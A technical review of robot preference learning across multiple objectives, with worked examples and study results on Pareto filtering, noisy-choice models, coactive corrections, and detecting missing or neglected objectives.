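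The first part penalises plans that are far from the target or have unpredictable costs. The last part favours plans from which the robot would learn more about its costs. A wider spread weakens the penalty, so the robot explores more.

In a simulation, a Mars rover repeatedly collected samples, with a target of 90 minutes and 6 micrograys of radiation per trip. On early trips, it drove through sand and then spent a long time washing. By trip 150, it had estimated the Pareto front fairly accurately and often chose the preferred trade-off. In another test, a robot arm unloaded a dishwasher for a user who preferred low risk to speed. It put a sturdy pitcher on a high rack but dried a fragile jar and set it on the floor. The researchers chose the targets in these tests, so the results don't show how well ordinary users would choose targets.

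Amorese and colleagues apply the user's preference only to Pareto-optimal plans, although they note that the plan closest to that preference may not be one of them. They reason that users don't know in advance which trade-offs are possible, so following their preference too literally could lead to needlessly poor plans. But a plan outside this set may suit the person better because it does well on something the robot doesn't measure, and the restriction would then exclude it.

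### How Pareto filtering can discard the best plan

Shaikh and Goodrich describe the Pareto-optimal plans as all the plans that make a satisfactory trade-off. That is true only if the objectives are complete. Earlier, the dominance test removed a parcel route with values (7, 7) because route B is better on both objectives. Suppose that A, B and C all cross a newly varnished floor, which the robot's wheels would mark, and the (7, 7) route goes around it. The owner actually wants to minimize the sum of minutes, disturbance and floor damage.

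| Route | Minutes | Disturbance | Floor damage (not coded) | Owner's cost | In the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 8 | 19 | Yes |
| B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 | Yes |
| C | 10 | 1 | 8 | 19 | Yes |
| Around the varnish | 7 | 7 | 0 | 14 | No |

The owner can see on the map that all three routes cross the varnish, but can't choose the route that avoids it because it isn't offered. The best available choice has a regret of 5. Computing the front more thoroughly wouldn't help, because the missing route isn't on the front.

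The loss is limited for the same reason as the regret from leaving out an objective. If the missing cost is added to the others, the regret can't exceed the difference in missing cost between the discarded plan and the plan that dominates it, which is 8 here. If every route crossed the varnish, filtering would cause no loss.

Adding the missing objective later returns plans like the fourth route to the set, and the plans already there remain Pareto-optimal unless there are ties. For example, if two routes both have values of (6, 6) and only one crosses the varnish, a planner that keeps one route for each pair of values may keep the wrong one.

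A planner could guard against unknowingly omitted objectives by also keeping plans that are only slightly dominated. A tolerance of 1 on each objective would have kept the fourth route. Nguyen and colleagues' method for unknown preferences might also find that route, since it compares actions and doesn't filter by coded objectives. The owner could also draw the route with waypoints. Each of these options gives the person more to review or more work to do.

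### More objectives and longer lists

If the engineer adds floor damage to the formula, the fourth route returns, but every extra objective tends to enlarge the front. Suppose there are 1,000 plans whose values on each objective are random and unrelated. List them from fastest to slowest. If the only other objective is disturbance, the $k$-th plan is Pareto-optimal only if it is the least disturbing of the first $k$, which has a probability of $1/k$. The expected number of Pareto-optimal plans is therefore

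$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{1000} \approx 7.5.$$

Extending the argument gives about 29 plans for three objectives, 76 for four and 157 for five. But real objectives are usually related. Travel time and battery use often rise together, which makes the front smaller, while speed and quiet usually conflict, which makes it larger.

Someone who goes through a list while remembering their favourite so far makes 28 comparisons for 29 plans and 156 for 157 plans, and each comparison involves more objectives. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that users could inspect a large set, and limited theirs to ten plans in the tests with partly known preferences. Among on-screen tools, the prism can show at most three objectives, and Shaikh and Goodrich suspect that mixing more colours would make their tools less intuitive.

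Even ten plans are too many to review for every parcel. Choosing from a set is more practical when the decision is important or when the person can reuse the chosen plan, as with a delivery route the robot will take every day.

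## Learning trade-offs from choices and corrections

When someone picks a plan from a set, the choice is evidence about how they trade one objective off against another. A robot that can infer how much weight they give each objective can plan the next delivery without asking them.

### Inferring weights from one choice

A robot could permanently discard all weights that conflict with a choice, but it might then lose the right ones after a single wrong tap on a screen. Most methods therefore assume that people usually choose the plan they prefer, and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a version of the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model. For plans $p$ and $q$ with weighted costs $J_w(p)$ and $J_w(q)$, it is

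$$P(\text{person chooses } p \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[J_w(q) - J_w(p)]}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At zero they choose at random, and at high values they almost never pick the plan that is worse under their own objective.

The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of weights and asks the person which of two plans they prefer. It multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with those weights would give that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

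Suppose the parcel customer is either hurried, with weights of 0.7 on minutes and 0.3 on disturbance, or quiet, with those weights reversed. The robot assigns each type a probability of 0.5, sets $\beta$ to 0.5, and offers routes A and C. The customer chooses C.

| Candidate | Cost of A | Cost of C | Probability before | Chance of choosing C | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 3.7 | 7.3 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
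| Quiet | 7.3 | 3.7 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If the customer chooses C again, the probability of "quiet" rises to 0.97, and if they choose A, it returns to 0.50. When there are infinitely many possible weights, the robot can't list them all, so it usually keeps a large random sample that reflects the answers so far.

### Choosing the next question

Some questions teach the robot more than others. A common rule is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain:

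$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big].$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the weights, because the person might find the choice hard. Before the customer answers any questions, asking about A and C gains 0.41 bits and asking about A and B gains 0.13.

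The second term matters because a robot that looks only for unpredictable answers may ask useless questions. If two routes have identical costs, the robot can't predict the customer's answer, but the customer would be guessing too. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found in simulations and a user study that accounting for the person's uncertainty made questions easier and learning faster.

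The robot also needs good pairs of plans to ask about, and *CRED* (2026) describes generating them as a major challenge. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) presents a method that looks for questions likely to be informative and reliably answered. It tests the method on tasks that include tuning a robot's controller.

People may also give poor information about objectives they aren't paying attention to. Merker and colleagues describe someone teaching a robot to carry coffee who keeps it away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to a person. Their robot detects this inattention from the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, treats all weights on distance from the person as equally likely, and tells the user to focus on that distance when answering questions.

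In simulation, starting from these corrected beliefs improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each helped. But the method assumes that users who hear the explanation ignore everything else. If someone still chooses a motion because it avoids the laptop, the robot will misread the answer as a preference about distance from people.

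### Learning from small improvements

In coactive learning, the robot proposes a plan and the person improves it a little, without having to find the best one. The robot then adjusts its weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \lambda\,\big[f(p_t) - f(\bar p_t)\big].$$

Here $p_t$ is the robot's plan, $\bar p_t$ is the corrected plan, $f$ lists a plan's cost on each objective, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. An objective's weight rises if the person's correction reduced the cost on that objective and falls if it increased the cost.

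For example, suppose the robot has weights of 0.7 on minutes and 0.3 on disturbance and proposes route A, at (1, 10). The customer moves part of the path away from the sofa, which gives (2, 8). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights become 0.6 and 0.5. Route A had the lower, and therefore better, score under the old weights, at 3.7 against 3.8 for the corrected path. Under the new weights, the corrected path scores 5.2 and A scores 5.6.

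Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, prove that many small improvements are enough. Suppose each correction closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the proposed plan and the best one, except for a shortfall $\xi_t$. After $T$ corrections, with $\lambda = 1$ and initial weights of zero,

$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{2C\lVert w^* \rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t,$$

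where $w^*$ is the person's real weights and $C$ is the largest possible length of the list $f$.

The robot always proposes the plan that scores highest under its current weights, so the person's correction can't score higher under those weights. In the proof, this limits the length of the learned weight vector to $2C\sqrt{T}$. The total improvement from all the corrections, measured by the person's utility, is the dot product of the learned weights and the real ones, so it is at most $2C\lVert w^* \rVert\sqrt{T}$. Dividing this bound by $T$ limits the average improvement, and dividing again by $\alpha$ limits the average gap.

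Under this bound, quadrupling the number of corrections halves the first term, but the second term may not shrink if the person keeps making the same kind of mistake. The theorem also assumes that the person's utility is a weighted sum of the robot's objectives.

### A marine survey robot

A scientist planning an underwater robot's route has to balance the value of the data against the risk of a collision, but may not be able to say how they weigh the two. Somers and Hollinger (2015), in *Coactive Learning with a Human Expert for Robotic Information Gathering*, used coactive learning to infer this trade-off from corrections.

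In the simulations, the computer drew a path over a map and a human expert improved it by moving one point. The map showed a single score for each location, which combined hidden maps of risk and information with weights of −10 and 30. Because the researchers knew these weights, they could check whether the algorithm recovered them. They tested two algorithms, each in 20 trials of 16 corrections.

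The ordinary update followed the right ratio fairly well until a bad correction moved it away. Mistakes are particularly damaging late in training, when the path is already good and most of the remaining changes are errors. Somers and Hollinger's alternative fits a normal distribution to the weight estimates from all the corrections and uses its mean. It accumulated error more slowly and learned the weights in 10 to 15 corrections.

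These simulations show that the algorithm can recover weights from imperfect corrections. They didn't test whether scientists' preferences are weighted sums, because the expert followed a map built from a weighted sum.

The researchers then tested the system at Puddingstone Reservoir in California, with depth and water temperature as the objectives. They compared the ratio of the two objectives along each path with the ratio of the learned weights.

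| Task | Learned ratio | Robot's path | Human's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, cool water | 2.47 | 2.48 | 2.45 |
| Near 6 metres and 27°C | 2.56 | 1.56 | 1.50 |

Somers and Hollinger partly attribute the mismatch in the second row to the tendency of deep water to be colder, which limits the ratios a path can achieve. But a path that maximises a weighted sum need not have measurements in the same ratio as the weights. The agreement between the robot's path and the human's is better evidence, though it comes from very few trips.

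In a further simulation, a scientist set waypoints for a slow underwater glider off Southern California, and the planner moved them to reduce the risk of hitting a ship or the shore. The learned weighting determined how far the planner would deviate from the scientist's route to reduce that risk. In some cases, the planner cut the risk by up to 51% while moving the path less than 0.8 kilometres. The scientist could then accept the new route or change the weighting.

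### Corrections to a robot arm

Jain and colleagues applied coactive learning to robot arms, whose many joints make them hard for most people to guide through a perfect motion. A user could pick a better motion from a ranked list on a touchscreen, or correct one point on the arm's path by pushing the arm or moving the point in a simulator. The robot's objectives described pairs of object properties, such as a liquid passing near something electronic, so a correction involving a bowl of water and a laptop could also affect how the robot carried a cup past a phone.

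The researchers tested the method on 16 supermarket checkout tasks and 35 household tasks. Experts had rated a large set of motions from 1 to 5. The table gives the rating of each method's top choice as a fraction of the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions only | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
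| Treat each correction as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The third method also learned from corrections, but it treated every corrected motion as the best possible one, so it accumulated contradictory examples. Somers and Hollinger's ordinary update assumed only that each correction was an improvement, but some of their expert's corrections were not.

In a small user study, five people trained one robot and two trained another. On average, they needed about three choices from the list and two direct corrections per task. Training took about 5.5 minutes per checkout task, which is reasonable for a task the robot will repeat but too long for a single delivery.

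### Planning before the weights are certain

A robot often has to act while several sets of weights are still plausible. If the person's utility is a weighted sum, the plan with the lowest expected cost is the best plan for the average weights. After the customer's first choice of C, the average weight on minutes is 0.36, so the expected cost is 4.2 for C and 6.8 for A.

Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, instead give the planner a range for each weight. In their example, a rescue robot has to reach a victim by a short route while avoiding fires. The weight on distance lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the weight on risk makes up the rest. The best route averages 6.66 blocks and passes 1.12 fire zones at one end of the range, and averages 8.89 blocks and avoids the fires at the other.

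The planner uses these values as limits and allows as many turns at the junctions as it can while keeping every combination of allowed turns within those limits. If fire blocks one road, the robot can take another allowed turn without replanning. The calculation took less than a minute on a model with about 114,000 states, but timed out after an hour on a smaller model of a different problem.

A plan can stay within the limits without being good. A route with a length of 8.89 and a risk of 1.12 would satisfy them, although both original routes dominate it.

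The limits can also exclude a good plan when there are three objectives, because the method computes them only from the most extreme weights. Suppose the plans have costs of (5, 0, 10), (5, 10, 0) and (9, 2, 2). The first weight is 0.2, and the other two can split the remaining 0.8 in any way. The extreme weights select the first two plans, so the limit on the first objective is 5. But someone who puts 0.4 on each of the other two objectives would prefer the third plan, whose first cost of 9 exceeds that limit.

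Chen, Boggess and colleagues tested their method online with 100 people, using three objectives. They asked about each person's preferences in four ways, including direct weights and comparisons of routes, and used the spread of the results as the range. Participants preferred a plan based on their own answers to an arbitrary plan 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They found a display of several allowed routes more informative than a single route 71% of the time, but showed no significant overall preference for it.

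### A language model as the judge

Asking people takes time, so some researchers now ask a language model instead. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Given data from two walks, the language model judged separately which one followed the commanded speed better, which was more stable and which was smoother. The researchers trained a scoring model for each objective on these judgements, then added the scores using weights they had chosen by hand.

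Asking several times about each objective separately produced rankings that matched an expert-written reward function 88% of the time for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. Rankings from a single question about overall quality matched the full reward function 63% of the time. Robots trained with the separate rankings followed speed commands about as well as those trained with the expert's function, and sometimes better.

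This saves engineers work, but it doesn't reveal anyone's trade-offs. The researchers defined a good walk, chose the three objectives and set the weights. They say the method needs no task-specific reward engineering, but they raised the smoothness weight from 0.1 to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles. They also measured accuracy against a formula instead of people's judgements.

A person's answers are evidence about that person, whereas a language model's answers are evidence about how the model interprets the instructions. If a family dislikes the sound of a robot's metal feet on a wooden floor, more answers from the model won't reveal it, but a person watching the robot might complain about the noise.

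### When the assumptions fail

Most of these methods assume the person's utility is a weighted sum. No weights fit the parcel customer who prefers route B to both A and C, but the noisy-choice model can explain those two choices as mistakes. The best-fitting weight on minutes is 0.5, which ranks B last.

More answers make the robot more confident but don't correct its error. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the customer gives the same two answers 20 times, the robot will assign about 95% probability to the weight being between 0.36 and 0.64, and will still never take route B. If the robot also estimates $\beta$ from these answers, the best estimate is zero, which treats the customer's choices as random even though they are perfectly consistent. The same can happen when the real reason for a choice is missing from the robot's objectives.

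Preferences can also change. In the earlier example with two types of customer, each choice between A and C multiplies the odds by about 6. If the customer chooses A ten times and then has a baby, the robot needs ten choices of C just to return to even odds. Giving less weight to old answers would help, but it would also discard useful evidence about someone whose preferences had stayed the same. Somers and Hollinger's method has a similar problem, because the averaging that protects it from a bad correction also makes it slow to adapt to a real change.

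The model of human error can be wrong too. If the robot assumes that $\beta$ is 2 when it is really 0.5, one answer makes it 99.9% sure which type of customer it has, although such answers are wrong about one time in seven. Mistakes may also follow a pattern. In a driving experiment reported in Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), one participant mistook some collisions for near misses, which the participant thought could be acceptable if the car kept its speed. A robot that treated those answers as accurate would learn to tolerate collisions.

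### Learning a nonlinear utility

A robot can avoid assuming a weighted sum by learning a more flexible utility function. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) uses a Gaussian process, which estimates the utility of every combination of objective values and how uncertain each estimate is. The method assumes that similar combinations have similar utilities. The learned function could rank B above both A and C.

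Bıyık's thesis compares this approach with a weighted sum in a game like mini-golf. Participants gave different scores to eight targets, and the robot had to learn where to hit the ball. A weighted sum is always highest near the corners of the area the robot can reach, so the weighted-sum method kept proposing shots to the edges. After 15 questions, the Gaussian process predicted people's choices more accurately, and participants rated its final shots higher. It also did better than the same model did with randomly chosen questions.

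Fifteen questions may not be enough when there are more objectives. A choice between two plans gives at most one bit of information, and learning a flexible function takes much more information than learning a weighted sum, which has only five independent weights for six objectives. If we divide each objective into five levels, two objectives have 25 combinations and six have 15,625. The robot doesn't need to ask about every combination, because it can generalise from similar ones, but it can't predict much about preferences for combinations far from any it has asked about.

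Neural networks are even more flexible, but their many parameters make it hard to keep track of which functions fit the answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a way to do this efficiently enough to choose questions by information gain.

Asking people more questions can also give them more bad experiences. Bıyık's thesis describes tests in which three people walked in a powered exoskeleton and rated its gaits. They had to walk with each gait to judge it, so the algorithm was designed to avoid gaits they were likely to find bad.

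### People who disagree

If a robot combines answers from several people, it may learn a trade-off that none of them wants. For example, if one customer wants speed and another wants quiet, it could give the two equal weight. Bıyık's thesis describes a method that uses people's rankings of several plans to learn a separate utility function for each group of preferences. The robot still has to decide whose preference to follow.

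*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) proposes settling conflicts between users by comparing arguments. In its example, a robot tests the physical condition of older people, and a caregiver may want to repeat a test that the patient doesn't feel safe doing. Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1 and can support or attack an option or another argument. The robot picks the option with the greatest final strength.

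To calculate an option's strength, the robot subtracts the strengths of the arguments against it from those in its favour. If the result is $E$ and the option starts at 0.5, its final strength is

$$0.5 \pm 0.5 \cdot \frac{E^2}{1 + E^2},$$

with a plus sign if $E$ is positive and a minus sign if it is negative.

Suppose the caregiver's argument for repeating the test has a strength of 0.6 and the patient's argument against it has a strength of 0.5. Each argument counts the opposite way for not repeating it. Repeating the test scores 0.505 and not repeating it scores 0.495, so the robot repeats it. If the robot then sees the patient stumble and adds an argument of strength 0.4 about the risk of falling, the scores become 0.459 and 0.541, and it stops. If two options tie, the robot can ask the people for more information.

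The robot can show the caregiver the chain of arguments that led it to stop. However, someone has to choose the base scores, which, like weights, determine whose reasons count most. A person who offers many arguments can also outweigh someone with a single good one, which could disadvantage a patient who finds it hard to speak.

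## Detecting and adding missing objectives

People sometimes correct a robot because of something that none of its objectives measures. If the robot can only adjust the weights on those objectives, it will change the wrong behaviour.

### A correction credited to the wrong objective

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup too close to someone, who pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no objective for distance from people, but it has one for height above the table. The push also lowers the cup slightly, so the robot learns to carry the cup lower.

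Suppose the weight on height is 0.2 per centimetre and her push lowers the cup by 5 centimetres on average. The coactive update described earlier, with $\lambda = 0.1$, raises the weight by 0.1 × 5, to 0.7. On the next trip the cup travels lower but just as close to her. If she pushes the arm away the same way again, the weight rises to 1.2. Each correction strengthens a preference she doesn't have, even though her corrections are consistent.

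### Measuring how well the list explains a push

The remedy that Bobu and colleagues propose relies on people not wasting effort. Someone who wanted the cup lower would push it straight down, so a mostly sideways push was probably about something else. The robot compares the actual push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed its listed objectives by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}.$$

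Here $k$ is the number of forces that make up a push, one for each joint of the arm. The estimate $\hat\beta$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in the noisy-choice model. A low $\hat\beta$ means that the person seems to be acting almost at random when judged by the listed objectives alone.

To simplify, suppose a push has only a sideways and a downward part, so $k = 2$, and only the downward part changes the cup's height.

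| Push | Sideways | Down | $\lVert u \rVert^2$ | $\lVert u^* \rVert^2$ | $\hat\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from her body | 4 | 1 | 17 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Towards the table | 1 | 4 | 17 | 16 | 1 |

The two pushes are equally strong, but the estimate is 16 times higher for the second.

The robot then calculates the probability $q$ that the person was correcting a listed objective, and scales the usual update by it:

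$$w' = w + \lambda\, q\,\big[f(p) - f(\bar p)\big].$$

If $q$ is 0.1 for the push away from her body, the weight on height rises to 0.25 instead of 0.7. If $q$ is 1, the robot learns as much as it would with the ordinary method.

To find out which values of $\hat\beta$ count as low, the researchers asked 12 people to interrupt a moving arm once each and correct the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. They calculated what the estimate would have been if the robot's list had included only some of these objectives. The estimate was significantly higher when the list included the objective the person was correcting, and close to zero when it didn't. Pushes meant to correct an unlisted objective also noticeably changed the listed ones, so an ordinary learner would have learned something false from them.

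Another 12 people then corrected a robot that learned as it moved. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others. In one task of each pair, the robot's list lacked the objective that needed correcting. Regret on those tasks was significantly lower with the cautious update than with the ordinary one (p = 0.001). When the objective was on the list, the two updates did about equally well.

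Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious update, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task or at understanding what they wanted. That is unsurprising, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't add the missing objective for distance from people.

### Why a poor fit is ambiguous

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole motion. The robot compares 19 sets of weights at nine levels of confidence, from 0.01 to 100, to find which combinations best explain the demonstration. Its objectives in the tests were efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people gave demonstrations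 in each of four situations.

| What people demonstrated | On the list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every set of weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that the person cared about the laptop |
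| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

In the third row, the robot failed to notice a missing objective. From the new starting position, many paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so the listed objective of avoiding the laptop explained them well. The robot would behave acceptably until somebody moved the laptop.

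The fourth row shows the opposite mistake, in which a listed objective seemed as if it might be missing. The robot's formula summed the cup's height at every point, so the ideal motion was to lower the cup to the table immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, which seems more natural, and the robot treated this as noise.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people behave. Someone who wants the cup lower may push it sideways because they are sitting at an awkward angle, and $\hat\beta$ will be low even though no objective is missing. A poor fit can also mean that the formula combines the right objectives in the wrong way. For example, the parcel customer who prefers route B to both A and C would look just as random, although the robot's list of objectives is complete.

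More evidence helps somewhat, because accidental errors tend to push the robot in different directions, while corrections for a missing objective keep pushing it the same way. But people can also repeat the same mistake. A longer or more flexible list of objectives also makes it more likely that some set of weights will explain any single correction, so the robot needs many varied examples before it can rule out all such sets.

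This ambiguity makes it hard to decide what the robot should do when its confidence is low. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could ignore the correction, or stop and ask what the person meant. Ignoring the correction is harmless if it was a slip, but if it was about a missing objective, the robot will keep carrying hot coffee too close to someone.

### Listed without a reliable weight, or not listed at all

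A robot can lack a usable weight for an objective for two reasons. The objective may be underspecified, meaning that it is on the robot's list of candidates but the robot has no good evidence about its weight. Or the objective may not be on the list at all, so the robot has no way to measure it.

Tests for objectives missing from the robot's list tend not to detect listed objectives that people ignored while demonstrating, and vice versa. Suppose distance from the laptop is on the list, but someone demonstrating how to carry a cup concentrates on keeping it upright and ignores the laptop. A weight of zero on that distance explains the demonstrations well, so the robot's confidence stays high. If distance from the laptop is not on the list, the robot can't check whether people paid attention to it, but the listed objectives may not explain why someone pushes the robot away from the laptop.

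Candidate objectives can come from an engineer, a model trained on data, or a language model that reads a description of the task. Language models make it easy to produce a long list, but the list may still be incomplete, and more candidates give the robot more ways to misinterpret a small set of demonstrations.

### Finding what demonstrations neglect

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, present a method, published in May 2026, for objectives that are on the list but underspecified. It extends the noisy-choice model by giving each objective its own level of attention $\beta_i$. The probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is

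$$P(\tau \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ measures how the motion does on objective $i$ and the robot now maximises the weighted sum. If $\beta_i$ is zero, every value of $w_i$ makes the demonstration equally likely. The robot therefore can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person didn't care about the objective or just wasn't thinking about it.

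The robot can, however, look for objectives that the person may have neglected. When people try to control something, it usually varies little between demonstrations. Suppose that in five demonstrations the cup tilts by 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 degrees and passes 10, 45, 25, 60 and 30 centimetres from the laptop. The person was probably controlling the tilt but not the distance. Since degrees and centimetres aren't comparable, the robot first simulates people who do and don't pay attention to each objective, and records how much that objective varies in each case. It then picks the set of neglected objectives that best explains the variation in the real demonstrations.

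The rule is less useful for an objective that was never tested in training. If the laptop is always at the far end of the table, its distance may vary little whether or not anyone cares about it.

Once the robot has found a neglected objective, it tells the person which one it is. For example, it might say that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop and ask for more demonstrations with that in mind. It then learns the weight for laptop distance from the new demonstrations and the other weights from the original ones.

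In simulation, a robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. After ten demonstrations that neglected one of four objectives, the robot asked for up to five more demonstrations. This worked better than asking about objectives at random, no matter which objective the first ten had neglected. It also worked better when they had neglected two objectives, though the size of the advantage varied.

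Twelve people then guided a physical arm under three conditions, in which the robot either asked for more demonstrations without comment, first performed the motion it currently rated best, or named the neglected objective. The table shows the average change in the learned behaviour's score, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best available motions.

| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Change in score |
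|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current best motion | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected objective | +0.021 |

The differences are statistically significant but small, and they don't show that naming the objective led people to give better demonstrations. The third condition was the only one in which the learning algorithm assumed that people had concentrated on the neglected objective. Without that assumption, the score in that condition fell by 0.017. When the researchers made the same assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

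The explanation changed what people attended to. Most said they had emphasised the objective it named, whereas people who had only watched the robot's motion often misidentified the problem. This supports naming the objective, because the algorithm's assumption is justified only if people concentrate on that objective. But the study always gave people a correct explanation, so it didn't test whether the robot could find the neglected objective. The explanation also didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and five participants preferred it while five preferred watching the robot's motion.

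### Asking about what was neglected

Guiding an arm is tiring, and the people who neglected an objective the first time may struggle with it again. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the October 2026 follow-up by Merker and colleagues discussed earlier, the robot instead asks people to compare two motions. It discards what it learned about the neglected objectives and assumes that the weights on irrelevant objectives are close to zero. Most of its uncertainty is then about the neglected objectives, so the usual rule for choosing informative questions selects questions about them.

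The experiments compared ten versions of the method and its alternatives in two simulated scenes, one with coffee and a laptop and one with a kitchen utensil and a stove. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected objectives, the new starting beliefs raised the score by 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement in any combination was the 30.8% mentioned earlier, which occurred after four questions in the stove scene. A version that only suppressed the irrelevant objectives gained less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected ones.

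Telling people what to focus on had mixed results in these simulations. When the demonstrations had neglected only one objective, the score rose at first and then fell as the robot asked more questions. The robot can't learn how much extra height above the table a person would accept to stay clear of the laptop if the answers concern only distance from the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain but haven't tested this.

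In the user study, 12 participants watched the motions in simulation and answered ten questions per task. The new beliefs and the explanations each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, although participants didn't significantly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named objective over the others.

People who answered questions reported far less physical demand than those who had guided an arm in the May study (3.8 against 31.7). Their overall workload was also lower, but not significantly. The comparison is rough because these were different groups of people.

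If the robot in the October method mistakes a well-demonstrated objective for a neglected one, it discards good evidence and has to recover that information by asking questions. The user study avoided this problem by giving the robot the correct diagnosis.

Both methods also use a language model to decide which candidates are relevant. In the May experiments, the researchers instructed it to keep an objective only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to reject doubtful cases. They counted a bowl on the simulated table as a distraction. If the bowl were a family heirloom, its owner might care about it more than about the laptop, but a filter based on typical people would probably remove it from the candidate objectives without anyone asking the owner.

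### Teaching the robot a new objective

When an objective is not on any list, someone has to give the robot a way to measure it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) combines this with the earlier confidence test. If $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold after a correction, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing objective.

To teach distance from a laptop, the person holds the robot's arm over the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. Each movement is called a feature trace. Along a trace, every earlier position should score higher on the new objective than every later one, so a trace with 21 positions provides 210 comparisons. The robot trains a small neural network to fit them, using the noisy-choice model to allow for human error. It assumes all traces start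 at about 1 and end at about 0, unless the person gives other values. It then adds the new objective to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the push it couldn't explain. This time the push raises the weight on distance from the laptop, and the robot plans a new path.

In tests with a physical arm and a user study in simulation, this approach needed less human input than learning the whole reward function from demonstrations, and it generalized better to new situations. Someone must still choose suitable measurements. When the network received both the positions and the orientations of the robot and objects, it found accidental patterns and learned poorly. The researchers therefore gave it only one or the other, which would exclude necessary information for an objective that depends on both, such as keeping a knife from pointing at a nearby person.

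*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) uses the same threshold. It collects 20 traces for most objectives and 40 for two complex ones, then draws smaller training sets from them. The threshold can't resolve the ambiguity described above, so if a clumsy push caused the low confidence, the robot would ask for traces for an objective that doesn't exist.

Users may find it easier to say what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system in which a language model edits the robot's objectives after a remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The model can add distance from the laptop as an objective, broaden it to distance from all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant objective such as distance from a bowl. It also writes the code that calculates each new objective. The robot then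 learns the objectives' weights from demonstrations.

The paper compares FLEX with ALGAE, which only adds objectives, with a method that starts from an exhaustive list and only removes them, and with a language model that rewrites the list in one step. In simulated navigation tasks, where 1 is the best possible score and 0 the worst, the results included:

| Method | Needs adding | Needs broadening | Needs removing | Needs all three |
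|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Only removes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Rewrites in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Starting with an exhaustive list was therefore not enough, even though the tasks were simple. In one study, 12 people typed corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intentions than the methods that only add or only remove objectives. The researchers had told them which preference to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics or a candle away from paper.

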